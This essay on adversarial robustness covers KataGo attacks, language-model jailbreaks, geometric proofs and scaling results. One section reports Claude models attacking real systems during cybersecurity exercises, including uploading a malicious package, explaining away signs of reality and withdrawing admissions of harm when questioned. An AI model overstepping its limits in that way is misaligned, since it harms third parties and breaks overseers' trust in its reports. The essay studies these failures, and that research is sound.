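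A new attacker, trained against this defended version, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and the attacker loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

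For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo seems to misjudge the position while its objective is still to win. If it had correctly predicted the loss and made the same moves anyway, the case for a different objective would be much stronger.

Someone could reply that these estimates are KataGo's learned objective, because the search ranks moves by them. On that reading, the learned objective ranks losing positions highly, and step 3 is correct. But the effect of search favours treating the estimates as beliefs about how to win rather than as its objective. When KataGo searches further ahead, it judges the decisive positions more accurately and loses less often, as one would expect if the estimates stand in for winning and the search corrects some of their errors.

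KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against one updated network, even when that network did little search. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: the developers' practice positions, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a different network design, the vision transformer. Each defence worked against attacks it had already faced, or at least made attacking harder, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

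| Defended system | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately from the rounds | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
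| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. All the other attacks in the table are variants of the ring, and a person who can defend against one can defend against the rest. Search still helped KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

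Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent a shape that human amateurs learn easily, even after many training examples that depend on it. This is a failure of competence, and it persisted through training, so a weakness that survives repeated training doesn't by itself show that a system has a different objective.

### Jailbroken language models

A successful jailbreak looks more like Mikulik's other kind of failure. The model understands the attacker's prompt and may write fluent, accurate instructions for something its developers trained it to refuse. Its capabilities have carried over to the strange prompt, but its tendency to refuse has not.

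Step 2 seems secure here, at least where the developers' policy clearly forbids the answer. Step 3 is less secure, because there are at least two possible explanations for the model's compliance. The prompt may disguise the request so well that the model fails to recognize it as harmful. Or the model may recognize that the request is harmful and comply anyway, because the prompt strengthens some other learned tendency, such as following instructions or staying in a role. The second explanation is closer to the model having a different objective, but a model with several competing tendencies may not have a single objective that step 3 could describe.

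Training against attackers reduces these failures but doesn't eliminate them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested a model trained this way with established attacks that adapt to their target. These attacks succeeded much less often than against the original model, especially when the attack prompts were readable text, but some still worked. As with KataGo, a weakness that survives training could be either kind of failure.

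### The same input in two situations

Some failures are unavoidable whatever the system's objective, because different situations can produce the same input, as when a real door and a painted one look the same to a camera. Suppose a model should carry out an attack in a harmless simulation but refuse when the target is someone's real computer, and it gets the same input in both cases. If it attacks with probability $q$, its chance of being wrong is $1-q$ in the simulation and $q$ in the real case. These add up to 1 for any system.

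What a good system should do then depends on the odds and the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the situation is real, given the input. Let holding back in a simulation cost 1, and let going ahead in reality cost $C$. Going ahead has the lower expected cost only if

$$pC<1-p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C<\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At $p=0.01$, going ahead is right only if the real harm is less than 99 times as bad as a wasted exercise. A system that follows this rule will occasionally cause harm because it was misinformed, which doesn't mean its objective is wrong. But a system that goes ahead when $C$ is far above the limit is either misjudging the odds or giving the harm too little weight.

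This question came up in 2026 after Claude models, wrongly told that they had no internet access, attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic, which develops Claude, said in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, where the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, where they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

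The main reason for the change is that the models had evidence that their surroundings were real, so the two situations gave them different inputs. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic later showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but during the incident it clearly described new evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

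Anthropic also replayed parts of the record with changes. When it added stronger signs of reality at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. With or without these signs, it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload instead.

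The other two models Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that included clues that the attack was unauthorised, which suggests that it falsely believed it had permission as well as failing to check. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but in Anthropic's replays of that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

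These results don't fit neatly into either of Mikulik's categories. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, so the models weren't pursuing a separate aim. But Mythos 5 wasn't merely misinformed either, because it mostly stopped when it was certain that harm would be real and carried on when harm was only likely. This resembles the agent that agreed with its training objective about certain outcomes and disagreed about gambles. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. By the rule above, going ahead then makes sense only if the harm is less than 19 times as bad as holding back. That might be true of registering an account, which Mythos 5 was doing at the time, but it is hardly true of publishing malicious software.

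Step 2 is uncertain here too. The behaviour departed from what Anthropic wanted, but that doesn't show it departed from the training objective. Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. Biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding such reasoning.

### Telling a mistake from a different objective

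Without further assumptions, observed behaviour can't show whether a fooled system has a different objective. KataGo's moves are equally consistent with a flawed player that wants to win and with a perfect player that wants to win except when it has built a ring of stones. A commenter on 2-D Robustness, citing work by Armstrong and Mindermann, made the general point that an observer who assumes an imperfect planner is perfect will infer the wrong goal. Another commenter proposed measuring competence separately from the objective by inferring a reward from the system's behaviour in new situations, then counting how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well on that reward. This proposal has the same problem, because inferring the reward already requires an assumption about the system's competence.

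Evidence about a system's objective can come from more than its behaviour. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning are one example. Researchers can also change what the system knows, or how long it searches, and see whether the failure goes away. Prompting can show whether the system already had an ability. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. So the model could understand and obey the limit, but its own recent activity tended to override it. However, the edited records used in replays don't perfectly reproduce the original environment, and a model that starts from the middle of an attack may simply continue it.

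Asking the model is easier but less reliable, because its answers changed with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when told that operators wouldn't read the answer. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

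Anthropic also used a tool that turns a network's internal activity into written descriptions. At 234 points the model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, and at 44 of these the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This could mean that the model's written reasoning didn't match how it represented the environment internally. But the tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up claims, and Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive on its own.

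The remaining option is to rebuild the situation and test other models in it. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. That was true, so the test can't show whether they would have stopped if the targets had been real.

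## Whether adversarial inputs must exist: proofs from geometry and counterexamples

The first step of the argument is that every trained system has adversarial inputs. Many successful attacks support this claim, but they can't rule out a better future system. In 2018 several groups looked for proofs that would cover every possible classifier. They used high-dimensional geometry to show that, under certain assumptions, almost every input is close to an error. The results depend heavily on those assumptions, and some trained networks make no errors at all.

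### Distances on a high-dimensional sphere

The proofs use concentration of measure, the fact that in a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that fills a fair share of the space. One example is the set of all points at distance 1 from the centre in 10,000 dimensions, with one dimension for each pixel of the greyscale cat picture. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/10,000 and a typical coordinate is about 0.01 in size.

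Now divide this sphere into two halves, according to whether the first coordinate is positive or negative. Since that coordinate is usually around 0.01 in size, nearly every point is within a few hundredths of the dividing line. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a standard bound on the share of an $n$-dimensional sphere that lies farther than $\varepsilon$ from one half:

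$$\text{share farther than }\varepsilon\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

With $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the exponential is about $e^{-12.5}$ and the share is at most 2.3 in a million. On a sphere in three dimensions, the share is 47.5% for the same $\varepsilon$. A distance of 0.05 is small on the high-dimensional sphere, where two random points are typically about 1.41 apart.

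The limit of 2.3 in a million holds for any region that covers half the sphere, even one made of scattered fragments. By the isoperimetric inequality, no such region has fewer points within $\varepsilon$ of it than a half-sphere does.

### Theorems about every classifier

Suppose the region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked how far from a random point the nearest error can be. The errors are farthest away, on average, when they all sit in a cap around one pole. If they cover a share $\mu$ of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest one is then roughly

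$$d\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For an error rate of 1% in 10,000 dimensions, this gives 2.33/100, or about 0.023. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.048.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version for any space with this kind of geometry. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than $b$ from a region covering half of it. If the errors cover more than $\alpha(b)$, then more than half the space is within $b$ of an error. Suppose instead that the points farther than $b$ from every error make up at least half the space. Then all but at most $\alpha(b)$ of the space is within $b$ of those points. The errors cover more than $\alpha(b)$, so at least one error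 is within $b$ of one of those points, which is a contradiction. A further step of size $b'$ reaches all but at most $\alpha(b')$ of the space.

If a classifier on the 10,000-dimensional sphere gets three inputs in a million wrong, more than half of all inputs lie within a distance of 0.05 of a misclassified input, and all but about two in a million lie within 0.1. The theorem also covers inputs made of independent parts. With 10,000 independent pixels and an error rate of 1%, an attacker who can change up to 231 pixels can cause an error on at least half the pictures. But pixels in photographs aren't independent, and a picture made of independent pixels looks like static.

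In both results, an attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the changed input wrong, and both assume that the classifier already makes some errors. They show that most inputs are close to one of these errors, but they can't show that a classifier must make any.

Shafahi and colleagues drop the assumption of existing errors. In their simplest theorem, the inputs are points on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, and each class $c$ has a bounded probability density. The number $V_c$ is the highest value of that density divided by the density of an even spread over the whole sphere. The classifier assigns every point to some class, and assigns at most half the sphere to class $c$. Then, for a random point $x$ from class $c$, with probability at least

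$$1-V_c\,\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\Big),$$

the classifier either gets $x$ wrong or gives a different label to some point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, measured along the surface.

This applies even to a perfect classifier, but only because any change of label counts as a successful attack. If the two classes are the two halves of the sphere, a perfect classifier changes its answer at the dividing line because the correct answer changes there. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) separates two standards. The first requires the classifier to match the true rule on every input near a test case, which corresponds to agreement with a training objective. The second requires its answer to stay constant there. The paper gives the example of parity, a rule that labels a string by whether certain bits contain an odd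 number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer, so a perfect parity classifier fails the second standard on every input.

The theorem also depends heavily on $V_c$. For a class spread evenly over half the sphere, $V_c$ is 2, and at $\varepsilon=0.05$ the guaranteed probability is above 99.999%. Once $V_c$ passes about 430,000, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. A class reaches that density if it fills one half of the sphere evenly except for an empty strip 0.046 wide along the dividing line. No change smaller than 0.046 can then move a member of the class across the line.

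Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make an assumption that sounds closer to real pictures. They suppose that a generator turns $d$ random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture, and that moving the numbers by a distance $t$ changes the picture by at most $Lt$. If no class has more than half the pictures, a change of size $2L$ to the picture can alter any classifier's answer on at least 83% of them. With $d=100$, $L=1$ and pictures scaled to a typical length of about 10, this change is about a fifth of a picture's typical length. Like Shafahi and colleagues, they count any change of label as adversarial.

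Fawzi and colleagues also compared their limit with real networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They estimated that a change of 10% of a picture's length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the pictures. A change of 0.02% was enough for an ordinary network, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a classifier fifty times as robust as the adversarially trained network, although they suspect the true limit is lower than their estimate.

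### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues tested their result on a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, either on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the network has to tell which. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 always gives the right answer, but this rule can be harder to learn from examples than to state. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that copying the label of the nearest known example fails, because the example nearest to a point on the outer sphere is usually on the inner one.

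A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by moving each point along the sphere it lay on, so that the correct answer never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

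They then trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that the geometry allows for that error rate. On this task, then, the way to increase that distance was to reduce the error rate.

One of the designs could get rid of them completely. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision rule amounts to rotating the input into new coordinates $z_1,\dots,z_{500}$ and answering "outer" if

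$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2>1.$$

This rule classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in that range. The network therefore has no adversarial inputs on either sphere, even though each sphere contains infinitely many points and concentration of measure applies to both.

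Trained on only a million points, the same design again made no errors on 20 million random tests, but most of its coefficients were out of range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at one in 100 billion or less. For a typical point, the coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low, so random testing would almost never reveal the problem.

Training can also move a network away from a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started a network with every coefficient in range, further training lowered the average loss, but after 1,000 steps a search could find errors. The average loss doesn't directly measure whether every answer is correct.

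### Whether real data fit the assumptions

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found early evidence that this matters. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone didn't require its errors to be that close.

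Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a more general test in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched a dataset for a region that contains a given share of the images but gains few more when expanded to include every image within the attacker's reach. For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, they found a region with 14.2% of the images that expands to 29.2%. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, with an ordinary error rate of 12.7%, failed on 53.0% of images under attack. Concentration of measure can't account for the gap between 29.2% and 53.0%. The gap was much smaller for handwritten digits, where the expanded region contained 8.3% of the images and the failure rate under attack was 10.7%.

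Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used a single flat boundary to find regions that expand even less. For CIFAR-10, this raised the estimated share of images that an imperfect classifier could still get right under attack from about 82% to above 93%. These are estimates of what the geometry permits, and training a classifier whose errors all fall in such a region may be much harder, or impossible.

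The number of pixels is not the main issue either. Shafahi and colleagues studied digit images enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's length, so its relative size stays the same. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, were much easier to fool than classifiers for digits enlarged to 3,136 values. They attribute this at least partly to CIFAR-10 images being more varied and more widely spread through the space of possible images.

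Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that the spread of the data determines whether a robust classifier can exist. They also use the word "concentration", but they mean that the data lie almost entirely in a tiny part of the space, which makes robustness easier. If an attacker who can make changes of size $\varepsilon$ causes wrong answers on at most a share $\delta$ of inputs, then at least one class must have nearly all its data in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

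The converse also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has all but a share $\delta$ of its data in its own region, and at most a share $\gamma$ within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' regions. Pal and colleagues show that some classifier then fails under attack on at most $\delta+\gamma$ of inputs. This classifier gives each class's label to everything within $\varepsilon$ of its region and then resolves the overlaps, which adds at most $\gamma$ to the failure rate.

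Pal and colleagues give an example on the sphere from the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. Points in the first class lie near a pole, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. In many dimensions the first class is packed extremely tightly around the pole, so $V_c$ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. A single flat cut separates the classes. If they are equally common, an attacker who can move points by 0.01 succeeds on only about 5% of inputs, nearly all from the tenth of the first class nearest the cut. Pal and colleagues give no general method for finding the robust classifier whose existence they prove.

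Another group of proofs avoids assumptions about the data by making the network random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extended these proofs to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of a picture. In the simplest case, reversing the sign of every input number reverses the sign of the network's output, so half of all rotations of an input give a positive output and half give a negative one. Concentration of measure also holds for rotations, so a slight rotation is almost always enough to change the sign.

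For a fully connected first layer with $d$ inputs, the change needed is on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length. For a convolutional layer, $d$ is the number of values at each position, so the bound is weak for a colour picture with three values per pixel. The theorem also covers only networks with a random first layer, as they are before training. It doesn't show that adversarial inputs must remain after training, and none remained after the squaring network was trained on the two spheres.

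### Networks that are right on every input

Some tasks are small enough to check completely. One example is addition modulo 113, where the input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112 and the correct output is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, so a computer can quickly run a small trained network on all of them. If every answer is right, the network has no adversarial inputs in this domain, and the geometric theorems about existing errors do not apply.

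A network can also be provably correct on an infinite domain. Veličković and Blundell (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, wrote that neural networks couldn't guarantee correct results on larger inputs even for sorting. But Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained networks that provably carry out certain algorithms on graphs of any size. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and one of the tasks is to find the shortest routes from a starting node.

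In their design, every node and edge is in one of a fixed, finite set of states. A node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, and its next state depends only on its current state and that message. Edge lengths and other numbers are kept separate from the states. The network can add, move and compare them, but they affect the states only by breaking ties between neighbours that otherwise rank equally. This leaves a finite number of possible transitions, which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked against the original algorithm. If every possible step is correct, the whole run is correct, however large the graph.

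The networks were trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and scored 100% on six tasks with graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. One of these tasks was breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node. On the largest graphs for this task, an older design got 98.5% of the nodes right, but it got every node right in 0.0% of the graphs.

The method relies heavily on the original algorithm. The training data included every intermediate step of the algorithm, and the length of its run determined how many steps the network took. Without the intermediate steps, networks trained on breadth-first search never reached a perfect validation score. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also can't guarantee that training will produce a correct network, so they have to check each one afterwards.

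The two-spheres network and the graph networks show that the first step of the argument is not true of every trained system. They don't directly refute the argument's conclusion, because a network that compares distances from a centre may have no learned objective. The shortest-route network is closer to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, since it compares candidate routes by length and keeps the shortest. But it learned that procedure from step-by-step demonstrations, which is different from developing an objective of its own.

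### What makes exact agreement possible

All these tasks have a correct answer for every input in the domain. The network must also be able to represent the correct rule. Gilmer and colleagues trained a squaring network on spheres in 2,000 dimensions with half the hidden units it needed for a perfect solution. Its estimated error rate was about one in a billion on the outer sphere and far lower on the inner one, but no amount of training could have made it perfect. It also helps if training doesn't have to find exact values. In 500 dimensions, each coefficient could be anywhere between 0.59 and 1.

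The training data must also distinguish the correct rule from other rules that fit the same examples. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the label of a string of bits is either its first bit or its second. If the two bits are equal in every training example, no amount of data shows which rule is correct, and an attacker can expose a wrong guess by flipping one bit. The red doors in the maze had the same problem. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, a reasonable number of random examples is not enough to learn robustly against an attacker who can flip one bit, except in trivial cases. A learner that can choose inputs and ask for their labels can do better. For example, it can learn parity exactly with one question per bit.

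People can know that a network is exact only if they can reduce the whole domain to a manageable number of checks, such as 12,769 sums, 500 coefficients or a finite list of transitions. Nobody has such a set of checks for recognising cats or refusing dangerous requests, partly because nobody has defined the right answer for every picture or every string of text. Proofs about image classifiers therefore usually cover much smaller sets, such as all slight changes to one photograph.

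## Whether more data, larger networks and more computing remove adversarial inputs

On the two spheres, more training data removed every adversarial input from the squaring network. One of the main disagreements in 2018 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early researchers in AI alignment, was whether scale would do the same for realistic tasks. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Zack Davis quotes both and asks whose view has held up better.

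Yudkowsky expected any function learned by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look typical but break the intended labelling. He thought a powerful enough intelligence could find them, and that no amount of computing anyone could obtain would remove them. He also doubted that a competitive training method without squiggles would exist by the time people tried to build general AI.

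Christiano's best guess was that a network needs more capacity, and so more data, to correctly classify every slightly altered natural image than to classify most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less directly than they seem to. Christiano was talking about altered versions of natural images, while Yudkowsky meant any input a powerful searcher might find. Yudkowsky's claim is also limited to obtainable amounts of computing, so Christiano could be right in principle even if robustness takes more computing than anyone can obtain. It therefore matters how much capacity robustness requires.

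### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that resembles Christiano's guess. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that causes it. If the labels are +1 and −1 and $L$ is 1, the input must move by at least 2 to change the output from one label to the other. If $L$ is 28, a move of about 0.07 may be enough.

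Fitting $n$ examples takes roughly $n$ parameters, just as solving $n$ equations generally takes $n$ unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke show that fitting them smoothly takes about $n\times d$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input. For a network with $p$ parameters, the law is

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the part of the labels' variation that the inputs don't determine, and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error falls below it. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to constant and logarithmic factors."

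MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each. If we treat $\epsilon/\sigma$ and the hidden factors as 1, a network with 60,000 parameters needs an $L$ of at least $\sqrt{784}=28$ to fit the labels. This lower bound falls to 2 with 11.8 million parameters and to 1 with 47 million.

The proof first considers a single function, fixed before the data is drawn. The proof assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure, which means that a smooth function of many variables has nearly the same value almost everywhere. The function therefore can't be near +1 on a large fraction of inputs and near −1 on another large fraction. One of the two values has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. If the labels are random and both are common, the chance that this function fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$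 parameters can represent very roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness sets a minimum size, and a network above it may still be far from smooth. They describe a function with $n(d+1)$ parameters that fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions smoothly by storing each example and placing a small bump around it. On a high-dimensional sphere, a new random point is too far from every stored example to land on a bump, so the function returns 0 there and doesn't generalize. The Lipschitz constant also measures the function's steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from any real picture. The law applies only when training pushes the error below the noise level, so it doesn't constrain a network whose training stops earlier.

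The number of parameters needed also depends on whether the data distribution satisfies isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that for general distributions, on the order of $n$ parameters may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends results of this kind from squared error to common classification losses.

Bubeck and Sellke give estimates for real data that they call highly speculative. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has about 14 million images of roughly 200,000 numbers each. They guess that the effective dimension, the number of ways the images actually vary, is about a hundredth of that 200,000. A robust network would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks already trained for robustness had between 100 million and a billion. They raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models didn't exist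 simply because the networks were too small.

However, Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Multiplying ImageNet's 14 million images by 40 gives 560 million parameters, and people were already training networks of that size. Bubeck and Sellke give a reason why such estimates may be too low for their purpose, but we can't yet use the law to work out how large a robust image classifier has to be.

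### Robust accuracy on image benchmarks

Researchers usually compare networks on this problem using RobustBench, a public leaderboard that reports robust accuracy. This is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks search for a change to each image, within a fixed limit, that makes the network misclassify it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network for each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

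| Images | Allowed change per pixel (of 255 steps) | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

More than ten years after the discovery of adversarial images, the best listed network for small photographs in ten classes still fails on a quarter of them under attack. Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the robust networks scored on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the benchmark.

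The leaderboard may be somewhat out of date, since its newest entry is from 2024. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using larger models and more artificial training images. The scores may also be too high, because a better attack could find failures that AutoAttack misses. All three networks in the table use a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024). In a small test in that paper, an attack adapted to the technique lowered accuracy further than the standard attack did, although the technique still helped.

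### What it would cost to reach human level

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to work out how far scale could go on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For perfectly realistic training images it is

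$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The constant $E$ remains however large they become.

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded from the formula that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and too little data. By correcting this, they raised the record from about 71% to 73.71%. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy grows slowly and levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best model took just over 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

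That is 75 million chip-years, which is physically possible but an absurd amount of computing for sorting tiny photographs into ten classes. So with the methods of 2024, Christiano's guess could be roughly right in principle and Yudkowsky's pessimism right in practice. However, the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and designs to reduce the computing needed.

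Bartoldson and colleagues then asked why the curve should level off below 100%. Three members of the team often misclassified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. From these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the three people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

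Three colleagues are a very small sample, but the result suggests that some of the missing accuracy comes from how the benchmark is scored. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a deer, "horse" is still scored as the correct answer.

### Larger changes and larger regions

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models on changes with no size limit, such as geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects and unusual artistic styles. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 3 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by about 13. By their formula for data, increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the rate from about 36% to 23%. Some of that improvement is due to model size, because the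 models trained on more data also tended to be larger.

The quality of the data also seems to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% and matched or beat models trained on about 155 times as much data. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a smaller network on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. It handled patterns with new shapes but not new colours. These tests mostly apply fixed alterations rather than search for the most damaging one, so they probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

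Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the whole region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They started from random noise, changed it until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then measured in how many directions the resulting images varied, using the participation ratio

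$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. If the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$.

For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, the ratio is about 10. For the region an ordinary network assigns to a class, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the "cat" region extends in almost every direction and contains mostly images that look like static. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs exist because a region that fills so much of the space is close to every picture. Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions that were farther from random noise, although none of the networks had been trained to have such regions.

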